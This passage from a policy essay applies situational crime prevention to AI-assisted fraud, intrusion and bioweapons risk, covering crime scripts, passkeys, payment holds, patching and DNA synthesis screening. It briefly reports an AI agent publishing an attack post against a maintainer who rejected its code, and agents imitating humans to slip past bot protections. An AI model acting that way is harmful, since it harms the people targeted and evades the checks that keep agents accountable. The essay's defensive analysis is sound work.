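Website owners can protect their sites more easily if they know which visitors are agents and who is responsible for those agents. In February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator was anonymous and came forward only later, so at first the maintainer had nobody to complain to.

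*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed shared systems that would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company and help others detect and remedy harm. Engineers have also been developing Web Bot Auth, a standard in which an agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. An agent using a false name would fail the check, but anyone who stole the secret key could still pass it.

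Criminals won't volunteer to identify their agents. *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that some agents can imitate human behaviour and get past protections. Identification would therefore mainly help legitimate agents earn trust. A site could let identified agents do more and place tighter limits on everyone else, for example on how many accounts they can open.

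But "everyone else" includes ordinary people. If a site can't tell an undeclared agent from a human, it has to either limit both or ask humans to prove that they are human. That burden seems reasonable for someone publishing software that thousands of companies will install, but it would be excessive for someone reading a newspaper.

### Making companies act

Many of these companies could do more to prevent crime but have little reason to, because someone else suffers the loss. Sampson, Eck and Dunham (2010), in *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention*, use the term "super controllers" for those who give guardians, handlers and place managers an incentive to act. A super controller doesn't deal with the offender or target directly. For example, an insurer can threaten to raise a landlord's premiums unless he stops people from dealing drugs on his property.

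Sampson and Eck list ten kinds of super controller, including markets, regulators, courts and the media. In one market example, University of Cincinnati administrators were creating a list of landlords who met basic safety standards, so that students could choose them over others. In 1992, Britain's Home Office similarly began publishing a ranking of car models by how often they were stolen, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to improve security. The ranking's effect is hard to isolate because car theft peaked at about the same time, and there are several possible reasons for that peak. A comparable ranking of AI providers could show how often independent testers got each provider's models to help with a serious crime.

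Regulators can also make a company pay for crimes it might have prevented. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most fraud victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so the receiving bank now has a strong reason to look for money mules among its customers. But the rule leaves out the telephone companies and online platforms where many scams begin, so they have less reason to act.

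Courts can hold companies responsible after harm has happened. Sampson and Eck describe a police officer in Oakland, California, who sued Motel 6's head office to make it deal with drug dealing and prostitution at its local motel. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to monitor their agents. The case would be a weaker precedent for misuse, because a developer could blame the criminal.

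There is some evidence that indirect pressure works. *Partnerships in policing*, a review of projects in which police worked through businesses, agencies and other third parties, found that these projects reduced crime and disorder without displacing it. Local police could approach most of those partners. The foreign developer of an open-weight model is much harder to pressure, so super controllers may achieve more through the banks, registries and telephone companies that the offender still has to use.

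These companies shouldn't have to pay just because they could have stopped a crime cheaply. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that being able to prevent harm does not by itself create a legal duty to do so. A bank can absorb the cost of better checks, but a volunteer who maintains free software might give up. Money or free security tools would be better incentives for volunteers than the threat of a lawsuit.

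Super controllers also need to know what went wrong. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all of their 18 incidents would fall outside the law's definition. If companies report only their worst failures, insurers and customers can't tell whether a developer has been careful or just lucky.

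### Surveillance by private companies

Encouraging companies to act as guardians encourages them to watch their customers. They watch millions of honest people to find a few offenders, usually without a warrant, and someone they wrongly suspect may lose a bank account or phone number without a hearing. Reimbursement rules and lawsuits could make this worse, because a company pays for the frauds it misses but seldom for the honest customers it turns away. Suspicion can also reflect prejudice. Reynald cites research in which women most often pictured criminals as poor, uneducated men from minority groups, and an automatic system could learn similar prejudices from past reports.

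Defenders of situational prevention reply that it can protect a target without watching everyone closely. Douglas and Welsh present place managers as less of a threat to privacy than cameras. A bank can delay every large first payment without reading anyone's messages, and a registry can inspect uploaded code without investigating the programmer's private life.

This reply is convincing for banks and registries, but much less so for a model provider that reads private conversations or a cloud host that inspects rented machines. Such monitoring also gives honest people who value their privacy a reason to run models at home. It is easier to justify for the few capabilities that could cause very serious harm than for ordinary scams, which a bank can often stop by holding the payment. A bank that does this should tell the customer why and offer a quick appeal, because an honest buyer who misses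 a deadline may lose the house they were buying.

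## Protecting targets and breaking the steps of a crime

Measures that protect the target, such as a bank's hold on a suspicious payment, work the same way whichever AI model the offender uses. But a fraud or an intrusion has many steps, and defenders can't guard them all equally well, so they first have to work out which ones the offender can't avoid.

### Crime scripts

*The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) adapted the idea of a script from cognitive science to crime prevention. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested that people know what to do in a restaurant because they have learned a script: go in, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish argued that crimes follow similar routines. A crime script describes, step by step, how offenders carry out one kind of crime, including the people, tools and places involved.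 Analysts use it to find where to interrupt the crime.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35* gives a simplified version of Cornish's script for joyriding. Joyriders get tools, enter a car park, loiter, pick a car without an alarm, start it, drive out, and later abandon or burn it. Taking the car is one of seven stages, and prevention can target others too. An immobiliser can keep joyriders from starting the car, an attendant can stop it at the exit, and police can watch the waste ground where joyriders dump cars.

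Cornish wanted each script to describe a narrow kind of crime. Someone who steals a car to export it has to disguise it and find a buyer, but a joyrider does not, so a measure aimed at buyers would affect only the exporter. Cornish also noticed that police tended to know most about the stages that helped them catch people, such as how thieves disguise stolen cars, and less about those where prevention might be easier. AI companies also know more about some stages than others, since they can see the messages a fraudster drafts on a hosted model but rarely the bank account that receives the money.

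Crime scripts can also be wrong. In *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, Dehghanniri and Borrion examined 83 studies that described how they built a crime script, and none had explicitly evaluated the script. Many scripts are based on court files, which describe the offenders who were caught.

### A bank impersonation fraud, step by step

Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed 19 studies of online fraud and related crimes. One of the most detailed, by Loggen and Leukfeldt, describes how criminal groups pretend to be a bank. A group obtains fake websites and messages, then recruits money mules. It contacts large numbers of people and collects the login details of those who respond. A member then phones the victim, claims to work for the bank and asks for the code that approves a transfer. The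 money goes to a mule's account, and the group withdraws it as cash or spends it on goods it can resell, such as cars.

The next table adds what an agent would probably change at each step.

| Step | What an agent makes cheaper | What the offender still needs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare websites and messages | Writing, translation and programming | Web addresses, hosting and phone numbers | Registries and telephone companies check new customers |
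| Recruit money mules | Advertising and answering applicants | Real people with bank accounts | Banks look for accounts where money arrives and leaves at once |
| Choose and contact victims | Research on each person and a personal message | A way past spam and call filters | Filters and limits on volume |
| Collect login details | Answering the victim's questions | A password that the victim can give away | A login that works only on the bank's real website |
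| Get approval for the payment | A convincing telephone call in the victim's language | A victim who trusts the caller | The customer hangs up and rings the bank's published number |
| Move the money | Very little | An account that will accept it | Payee checks and delays |
| Cash out | Finding buyers for goods | Someone to collect the cash or goods | Withdrawal limits and recall of stolen money |

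An agent helps most with the steps that consist of writing and talking, and least with those that involve a bank account or a physical object. Leclerc and Morgenthaler found that in most of the scripts, offenders communicate with the victim, recruit outsiders and use money mules. An agent can replace only part of this. The outsiders include bank employees who sell customers' details and postal workers who intercept letters. A bank can therefore make this fraud harder without targeting AI, by limiting which employees can look up a customer.

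Mules are a particularly good point at which to intervene, because without them offenders would have to receive the money themselves, and the bank or the police could then identify them. But Leclerc and Morgenthaler knew of no script research on laundering through cryptocurrency or gift cards. If fraudsters can persuade victims to pay that way, they need fewer mules than these scripts imply.

The scripts also predate capable agents. They are probably still a good guide to the steps a fraud needs, but a poor guide to how many people it takes. Ransomware groups in one of the studies typically had around 15 members, but in 2026 a single hacker had agents do most of the work in a ransomware attack.

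### Combining measures

Measures at different steps multiply one another's effect. The invented fraud from earlier succeeds on 1% of its targets, earns $500 from each success and costs $0.50 per attempt with an agent, so it stops being profitable when fewer than 0.1% of attempts succeed. One measure that stops half of the attempts would lower the success rate only to 0.5%. Four such measures in a row would let through one attempt in sixteen, which would lower the success rate to about 0.06% and make the fraudster lose money.

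This assumes that each measure has the same chance of stopping every attempt that reaches it, which is optimistic. Someone who believes his bank is calling may ignore the spam warning, read out the code and dismiss the payee check, all for the same reason. Suppose a fifth of the people who would have fallen for the fraud trust the caller so completely that they override all four measures. The success rate would then be 0.25%, and each attempt would make a profit of $0.75.

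At least one measure should therefore work even when the victim is completely convinced. A payment hold that the customer can't waive would make this fraud unprofitable if it let the bank stop two-thirds of the remaining payments.

Bulk email is harder to make unprofitable. Hartel and Junger (2019), in *Computer science*, cite an estimate that phishing can be profitable even if only one in 100,000 attempts succeeds. At $500 per success, each message would earn an average of half a cent. A simple mass mailing can be profitable at that rate, but an agent that holds a conversation with each target costs too much. Filters may therefore be better at deterring fraudsters from long personal conversations than at ending email fraud.

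### How well the main measures work

Criminologists have rarely tested situational measures online. *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes* (Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, 2022) reviewed 352 articles and found that most research applying the approach to cybercrime used only a few of the 25 techniques. For *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), the Dutch crime research institute NSCR looked for studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and had a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. In several of these, researchers let hackers into decoy computers and showed some of them a warning. The banners shortened the intrusions but did not reliably reduce their number.

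Most figures for other measures come from companies' own records. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the measures at random, but it is still useful where the differences are large.

Phishing-resistant login has the best results. A passkey or security key holds a secret that never leaves the user's device and works only on the website where the user registered it. A fake website therefore receives nothing that would open the real account. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message had blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks on its users' accounts. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who buy a security key are probably more careful than average, but the design should protect other people too. It should also work against an AI agent, because a more persuasive message can't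 make the device sign in to the wrong site.

Passkeys do not stop fraudsters from persuading victims to log in and send the money themselves. As banks make accounts harder to steal, more fraudsters are likely to try this.

Payee checks and delays are meant to deal with such payments. A payee check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, so it can expose an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number. It helps much less when a caller has told the victim what name to expect. Britain's largest banks introduced these checks in 2020. The trade body UK Finance reports that losses to scams in which customers made the transfer themselves rose from £421 million that year to £583 million in 2021, then fell to £451 million in 2024. Banks changed many other things in those years, so the totals are very weak evidence of how well payee checks work.

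Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay gives the victim time to end the call and talk to someone else. Because fraudsters depend on urgency, this is likely to help, but how much depends on whether the bank holds the right payments and whether customers change their minds before the hold expires and the money is sent.

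Companies can require employees who receive an unusual payment request to call back the person who supposedly made it, on a number the company already has. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the finance director and everyone else on the call were fakes. A call-back would have exposed the fraud however good the fakes were, because the fraudsters did not control the real finance director's phone.

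There is some support for relying on staff in this way. Junger, Wang and Schlömer (2020) studied fraud against businesses and identified vigilant employees as the most effective form of prevention. But clumsy language and odd voices used to help employees notice fraud, and an agent can avoid both. A rule is more dependable because employees can follow it without first becoming suspicious. It also protects them if a manager complains about the delay.

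Secure defaults protect people who never make decisions about security. Criminals had long used macros, small programs inside documents, to infect computers. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that use of macros in the email attacks it tracked fell by about two-thirds between October 2021, when Microsoft announced the first of these changes, and June 2022. Use of container files, such as compressed archives, rose by nearly 175% as attackers looked for another way to deliver their programs.

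The attackers clearly changed their method, which is the form of displacement that criminologists have rarely measured. They did so within months, before they had capable agents to help them. The percentages have different bases, so they do not establish how much of the benefit the attackers recovered.

### The race to fix software flaws

Attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, so an owner is exposed from the day attackers have a working attack until the day the owner installs the fix.

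Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches gives some idea of how quickly software flaws were fixed and exploited before AI agents were involved. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be used by attackers, and about 8% were still unfixed after a year. Mass attempts to exploit a listed flaw appeared after a median of five days.

AI has since helped defenders find flaws (Mythos Preview) and attackers turn published fixes into attacks (GLM-5.3). The table shows what happens to different owners if attackers need half a day instead of five days.

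| Owner installs the fix after | Days exposed if attackers need five days | Days exposed if attackers need half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 days | 0 | 2.5 |
| 55 days | 50 | 54.5 |

Faster attacks matter most to careful owners, who used to be safe if they installed fixes within a few days. An owner who takes 55 days was already exposed for seven weeks, so the extra four and a half days make little difference. The falling cost of building an attack is a bigger concern for that owner. Attackers have used only a small share of the flaws that software makers publish, partly because each attack took skilled work. If an agent can build one cheaply, flaws in obscure programs become worth using too.

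Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more in the long run depends partly on whether both find the same flaws. If an open-weight model released in the summer mostly finds flaws that a better hosted model found the previous winter, defenders who had the hosted model can fix them first. If a large program contains so many flaws that each search turns up different ones, fixing a thousand still leaves plenty for attackers. Finding the same flaws seems more likely in mature programs that change slowly, and finding different ones seems more likely in the large amounts of new code that companies now write with AI.

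Finding a flaw can harm users who never install the fix, because publishing the fix also alerts attackers to the flaw. Hartel and Junger list prompt patching as a way to discourage imitation, since hackers often reuse one another's methods. However, patching only discourages them if most targets have the fix.

Many owners can't install a fix for flawed software. The maker of an old device may have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates. A hospital may need the supplier's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and a factory may be able to stop its machines only once a year. Other owners don't know that something they bought contains the flawed program. Connected household devices are often sold with little thought for security. *BAKE*, a 2025 study of security in biotechnology products, describes expertise as "often siloed" and guidance as fragmented, which leaves manufacturers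 unsure what they should comply with.

The best protection for such systems is usually to keep attackers from reaching them. Hartel and Junger describe putting an organisation's public web server in a separate zone, so that breaking into it does not automatically give access to the internal network. A hospital can keep an old scanner off the internet and let it exchange data only with the few computers that need its images. The flaw remains, but a model that can exploit it still needs a way to reach the scanner.

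### Arms races and crime harvests

Even a measure that works now may stop working. Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001–02) described a "never-ending arms race" between offenders and prevention. Car thieves had learned to silence a common alarm with quick-setting foam. A new universal spanner, not designed for crime, let thieves undo the unusually shaped bolts that protected fittings in public buildings. Ekblom concluded that knowledge of what works loses value over time and that crime would surely increase unless defenders innovated faster than criminals.

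The last claim is too strong, since car theft stayed far below its peak even after thieves found ways around immobilisers. How quickly offenders adapt still matters, because a measure that works for ten years prevents much more crime than one that works for ten weeks.

*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from biology to distinguish several ways new methods of crime arise. Two are especially relevant to AI agents. Offenders may come under pressure because a measure has blocked their usual method, as when Microsoft blocked macros. They may also find an easier or more rewarding method while the target stays the same, often because a new tool has appeared. Defenders who watch only for reactions to their own measures will miss the second kind.

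Hammocks and colleagues stress that offenders can copy a successful method from one another at once, whereas biological evolution takes generations. Cornish had earlier argued that an individual offender's scripts grow mainly through learning to overcome obstacles. An experienced burglar has more responses ready than a beginner when something goes wrong. An agent can give the beginner some of those responses, and one person can pass the agent's instructions to thousands of others.

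Defenders shouldn't treat every new trick as the start of a trend, though. Hammocks and colleagues count a new method as evidence of a real change only if it persists, and Ekblom warned that false alarms also do harm.

Ken Pease used the term "crime harvest" for the surge in crime that follows when companies sell a desirable new product without considering how people might steal or misuse it. Ekblom gives mobile phones as an example. Manufacturers add security afterwards, or customers have to put up with inconvenient precautions. Ekblom ranked this as the worst response, watching for new threats and reacting quickly as better, and anticipating them before launch as best.

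In *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, Johnson (2024) argues that academics, police and governments have mostly reacted to crimes after they happen. He wants them to study possible futures to identify opportunities for crime early, including crimes that involve AI. It is hard to know how well this works, because crimes prevented after a forecast cannot be counted. Testing products is more straightforward. When Ekblom wrote, British insurers were already paying a laboratory to attack new car models, and he proposed testing other goods the same way.

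AI agents could produce a crime harvest of their own. A company that lets an agent pay invoices creates a new target, because a fraudster can try to deceive the agent instead of the accounts department. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against the risks. Makers of payment agents could apply the older lessons before launch, for example by requiring a person to approve each new payee and setting a low spending limit that the customer has to raise deliberately.

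These defaults will need maintenance. Hartel and Junger describe an internet provider whose system for blocking illegal images leaked the list of blocked sites, so offenders could use it to find out which sites to avoid. Richard Clayton, who studied the case, concluded that a "fit and forget" approach to preventing crime online was bound to fail. Immobilisers, however, succeeded partly because owners could forget about them. Automatic updates can reconcile the two findings, because the manufacturer keeps adapting the protection while the owner does nothing. The manufacturer must then keep paying for that work for as long as people use the product.

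### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

Resilience includes blocking an attack, limiting its damage, and recovering from it. A company with good backups may lose a day of work to ransomware instead of paying to get its files back, but backups don't stop an attacker from publishing stolen data.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely on aligning models and restricting their spread. They also argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by human and organisational change than by the technology.

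That last argument can also count against them. If organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to replace old systems and adopt passkeys, whereas an offender working alone needs nobody's approval to use a new model. Offenders also have bottlenecks, such as finding mules, but an intruder who wants data or computing power may avoid them. Even well-funded defenders can be slow. Verizon's figures come from organisations that had someone tracking their flaws.

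Kapoor and colleagues would reply that the slowness of institutions is a reason to reform them, and they propose research on how. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* takes a similar position in response to a writer who thinks AI's unexpected abilities in hacking and biology justify exceptional measures, including limits on what companies may release. The essay describes the costs of such measures and favours building resilience, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

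Kapoor and colleagues have the better case on fraud and most intrusions, because the relevant measures exist, they work against every model, and open-weight models will catch up whatever hosted providers do. But their critics are right that some targets will be protected later than others, which is a reason to restrict the most capable hacking models for a few months while defenders work. The argument for relying on resilience is weaker where one successful attack could cause irreversible harm.

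### People and organisations that cannot pay

If only large companies adopt better login systems and patch their software faster, attackers will have more reason to target small firms, schools, charities and town councils, much as British thieves turned to older cars without steering locks.

Agents may make this worse even without displacement. Small organisations used to have some protection because they weren't worth the effort of attacking. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, computing cost about $50 per break-in. At that rate, an intruder using an agent could profit from a firm expected to yield $200, which would not have covered the cost of a person's labour. Ransomware groups with human staff tended to concentrate on larger victims because they had to research and negotiate with each company.

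Individuals face the same change. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, describes highly personalised attacks that cost the attackers very little. It cites the FBI's figures for 2024, when people reported 859,532 internet crimes. The reported losses came to $16.6 billion, a third more than in 2023, and averaged about $19,000 per complaint. A loss of that size, a nuisance to a large company, could take most of a pensioner's savings.

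The measures can also exclude people. When Google tested its login checks, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked to use it. Passkeys are harder to use for people who share a phone or can't afford a recent one. A call-back rule needs at least two people, but the owner of a small business often makes all the payments alone, so her bank would have to provide the second check.

The fairest measures reach everyone without requiring a purchase or a decision. Examples include automatic updates, filters run by telephone companies and payment holds that apply to all customers. When protection costs money, governments and large companies could pay for it first where attacks are most frequent. Crime tends to hit the same victims repeatedly, so a bank could send a free security key to each customer who has just lost money to fraud. Somebody also has to pay to replace or isolate systems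 that nobody can update, such as an old scanner in a poor hospital.

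## Many actors and rare catastrophic harm

Halving the number of frauds would be a great success because each one does limited damage, but the same reduction in attacks might not be good enough if even one could kill thousands or millions of people.

### How large a reduction would be enough

Suppose a million people hold an AI agent that could help them cause mass deaths. Each year one holder in 100,000 tries, and 5% of the attempts succeed. These numbers are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

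1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.05 = 0.5 disasters a year

That is an average of five disasters in ten years. If the attempts are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of disasters. For n = 5, the chance is about 99%.

| Reduction in the success rate | Disasters expected in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
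| None | 5 | 99% |
| 40% | 3 | 95% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 10% |

Immobilisers reduced Dutch car theft by 40%, one of the best results in situational prevention. The same reduction here would hardly change the chance of a disaster within ten years. To bring that chance down to 10%, defenders would have to reduce the share of attempts that succeed from one in twenty to about one in a thousand.

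Halving the success rate would still be worth a lot. It would prevent two or three disasters a decade on average and double the average wait for the first one from two years to four, giving people more time to prepare. But if a single disaster could do permanent damage, the last column matters more than the middle one.

It would also be very hard to tell whether a measure had worked. If the true rate were one disaster in 20 years, about 61% of decades would pass without a disaster even if nobody did anything to prevent one. Defenders can count failed attempts, or pay testers to attack a particular barrier, but they can't learn from either how many people will try or what else those people might do.

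### When attempts depend on one another

The model assumes that rates stay constant, which is unlikely. If the number of holders grew from one million to 50 million, the growth would cancel out a 98% cut in the success rate.

Attempts may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method exists that works for half the people who try it, and a 90% chance that nothing works. The average success rate is still 5%, and the expected number of disasters in ten years is still five. But the chance of at least one disaster falls from 99% to 10%, because every attempt fails if no method works. If one does work, there would be about 50 disasters. Making each attempt half as likely to succeed would barely change the 10% chance of at least one disaster, whereas removing something that every version of the method needs, such as a scarce material, could prevent all 50.

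Attackers may also copy one another. If each disaster led to an average of half a disaster more, the original five would eventually become ten. Halving the success rate would reduce that total to about 3.3, because the copycat attacks would fail more often too. Partial measures therefore prevent more disasters when attacks spread by imitation, although they are no more likely to prevent the first one.

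### Metal detectors and other hard targets

Terrorism is the closest available test of situational prevention against rare catastrophic harm, because it is much rarer than theft and some terrorists want to kill as many people as they can. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman applied the situational approach to terrorism in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), arguing that terrorists depend on opportunity as other offenders do. They divided that opportunity into targets, weapons, everyday tools such as vehicles and false documents, and the conditions that make an attack easier. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guidance for police chiefs follows this approach, and its principles of target hardening start with a reminder that attacks are very rare.

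The best-known success is the screening of airline passengers with metal detectors. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, rates it "Promising" because it significantly reduced hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether attacks changed when each of six policies began. They modelled the different kinds of attack together to see whether a fall in one came with a rise in another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased.

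Some of this displacement was probably malign, since most hijackings ended without deaths, while an assassination by definition kills someone. According to the NSF, the American science-funding agency, Sandler reached a similar conclusion about secured facilities in general. Terrorists who bypassed them and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but harmed more people.

In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018), Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found no support for the idea. However, their 2020 paper, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose by 41 percentage points, from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Excluding Iraq and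 Afghanistan, the share rose by 18 points.

More than half of the increase therefore seems to come from two countries where the United States was at war. A higher share of fatal attacks also doesn't have to mean more deaths. If attacks fell from 100 to 30 while the fatal share rose from 23% to 64%, the number of fatal attacks would fall from 23 to 19. Security may simply have discouraged the less determined attackers. That would still be a problem for anyone relying on security to prevent the worst attacks, because the remaining attackers would be the most dangerous.

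Determined groups appear to choose methods that suit well-defended targets. *Suicide attacks and hard targets* uses records of at least 22,000 attacks between 1970 and 2016. It found that militants used suicide attacks more often against well-defended targets and were more likely to carry them out successfully there. This is a correlation, so it can't show that the defences caused the change of method.

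The most favourable result comes from Israel's West Bank barrier, which Perry, Apel, Newman and Clarke (2016) evaluated for 1999 to 2011. Israel built the barrier in sections at different times, so they could compare attacks near finished and unfinished parts. They concluded that the barrier and the security operations around it reduced attacks and deaths with little if any displacement. The barrier's effect is hard to separate from that of the operations, and the level of violence changed for political reasons over the same years. The barrier has also harmed Palestinians, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice advised that building it in occupied territory was illegal.

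All of this rests on little research. Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. According to the review, metal detectors reduced hijackings, but some other measures had no detectable effect and may have made terrorism more likely. None of these studies covers attacks that could kill millions, because too few have been attempted for researchers to measure whether countermeasures work.

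### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered attacks on that scale in the 2019 paper that introduced his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, nuclear weapons are easy to make. Governments could not keep them from individuals by guarding a few rare materials, and a few people could destroy many cities.

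*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a response to Bostrom's paper, quotes him as being concerned with events at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He thought the world was exposed to such events because governments have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and because people's motives vary enormously. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes his term for the most dangerous people, "the apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". He assumed that a large enough population will always include some of them.

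Bostrom concluded that making a vulnerable world safe would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance. That could mean watching almost everyone, which might create new extremists and would be catastrophic in the hands of a tyrant. The reasons for thinking that the apocalyptic residual is less dangerous than he feared therefore deserve scrutiny.

One reason is that very few people have ever tried to kill on this scale, although many have had access to chemicals, vehicles and guns. The model is as sensitive to the rate of attempts as to any other input. If one holder in ten million tried each year, instead of one in 100,000, the chance of a disaster in ten years would be about 5%. Capable agents don't give anyone a new reason to kill, so this point mostly still holds. But some people who wanted to cause mass deaths presumably never tried because they knew they would fail.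 We can't tell from the historical record how many there were, and an agent might persuade some of them that they could succeed.

Another reply is that people who want to cause mass harm rarely have the ability to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It turned to a nerve agent and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Becoming competent takes years of study among teachers and colleagues, and few people keep a murderous ambition for that long without anyone noticing.

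Capable agents weaken this reply most. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the motive, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, we would expect fewer than one to have both. If agents allowed one person in 1,000 to do what only the skilled could do before, we would expect 80 people to have both the motive and the ability. These figures are also invented. An agent can explain a laboratory procedure, but knowledge is only part of skill, and the user still needs equipment, materials and practice.

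The last reply is that planning leaves traces. A group has to recruit members, who may talk, and consult experts, who may become suspicious. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can avoid both, but he still has to obtain physical supplies, usually from a company that could refuse or report him. For biological weapons, these purchases are the obvious place to apply situational prevention.

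### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus might want to buy its DNA the same way. Companies that sell DNA started to worry about this after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and in the mid-2000s they developed software so that they could voluntarily check orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

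A company first compares the ordered sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. It also checks the customer. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes American guidance under which companies should verify that whoever receives such a sequence has a legitimate use for it, and keep records when it changes hands. Under the same guidance, makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, should check sequences before the machines make them.

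In situational prevention terms, the companies are place managers who control a tool. The checks are a small burden on honest customers, since most orders contain nothing suspicious. An offender can use an agent to help design an order, but the company can still refuse to ship it.

Many companies still don't screen synthetic DNA orders. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. According to Miller's *AI Bioweapons* (2026), when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 sent it. If the other 80% of orders are checked in some way, this result suggests that many of the checks were not very good.

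A further problem is that AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four screening programs that had recently been updated to detect such sequences. Two detected them reliably, and the other two improved after a further upgrade. The result is encouraging, but the developers knew what kind of alteration to prepare for. Horvitz calls for new approaches to screening because AI methods will keep changing.

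*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes what success would look like by 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds protection against biological threats. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If offenders chose suppliers at random, and the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of dangerous orders would fail. In the invented model, cutting successful attempts by 72% would leave a 75% chance of a disaster in ten years.

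Offenders won't choose a supplier at random if they can find out which ones don't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public statements to leave offenders uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. LoJack worked similarly, since American thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter. Requiring every supplier to screen would be more dependable than keeping secret which ones don't.

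### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy that turned voluntary DNA screening into a condition of federal funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

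The policy also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to verify the screening systems and have testers try to get past them. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

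The policy does not apply to companies, laboratories and individuals who use private money. Most people in the apocalyptic residual presumably don't receive federal funding, so the policy will mainly affect them if suppliers treat all customers alike. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes several American biosecurity experts who welcomed it but saw gaps. Kevin Esvelt hoped it would lead companies to screen everyone. Drew Endy doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the rules cover only new machines and apply only in the United States.

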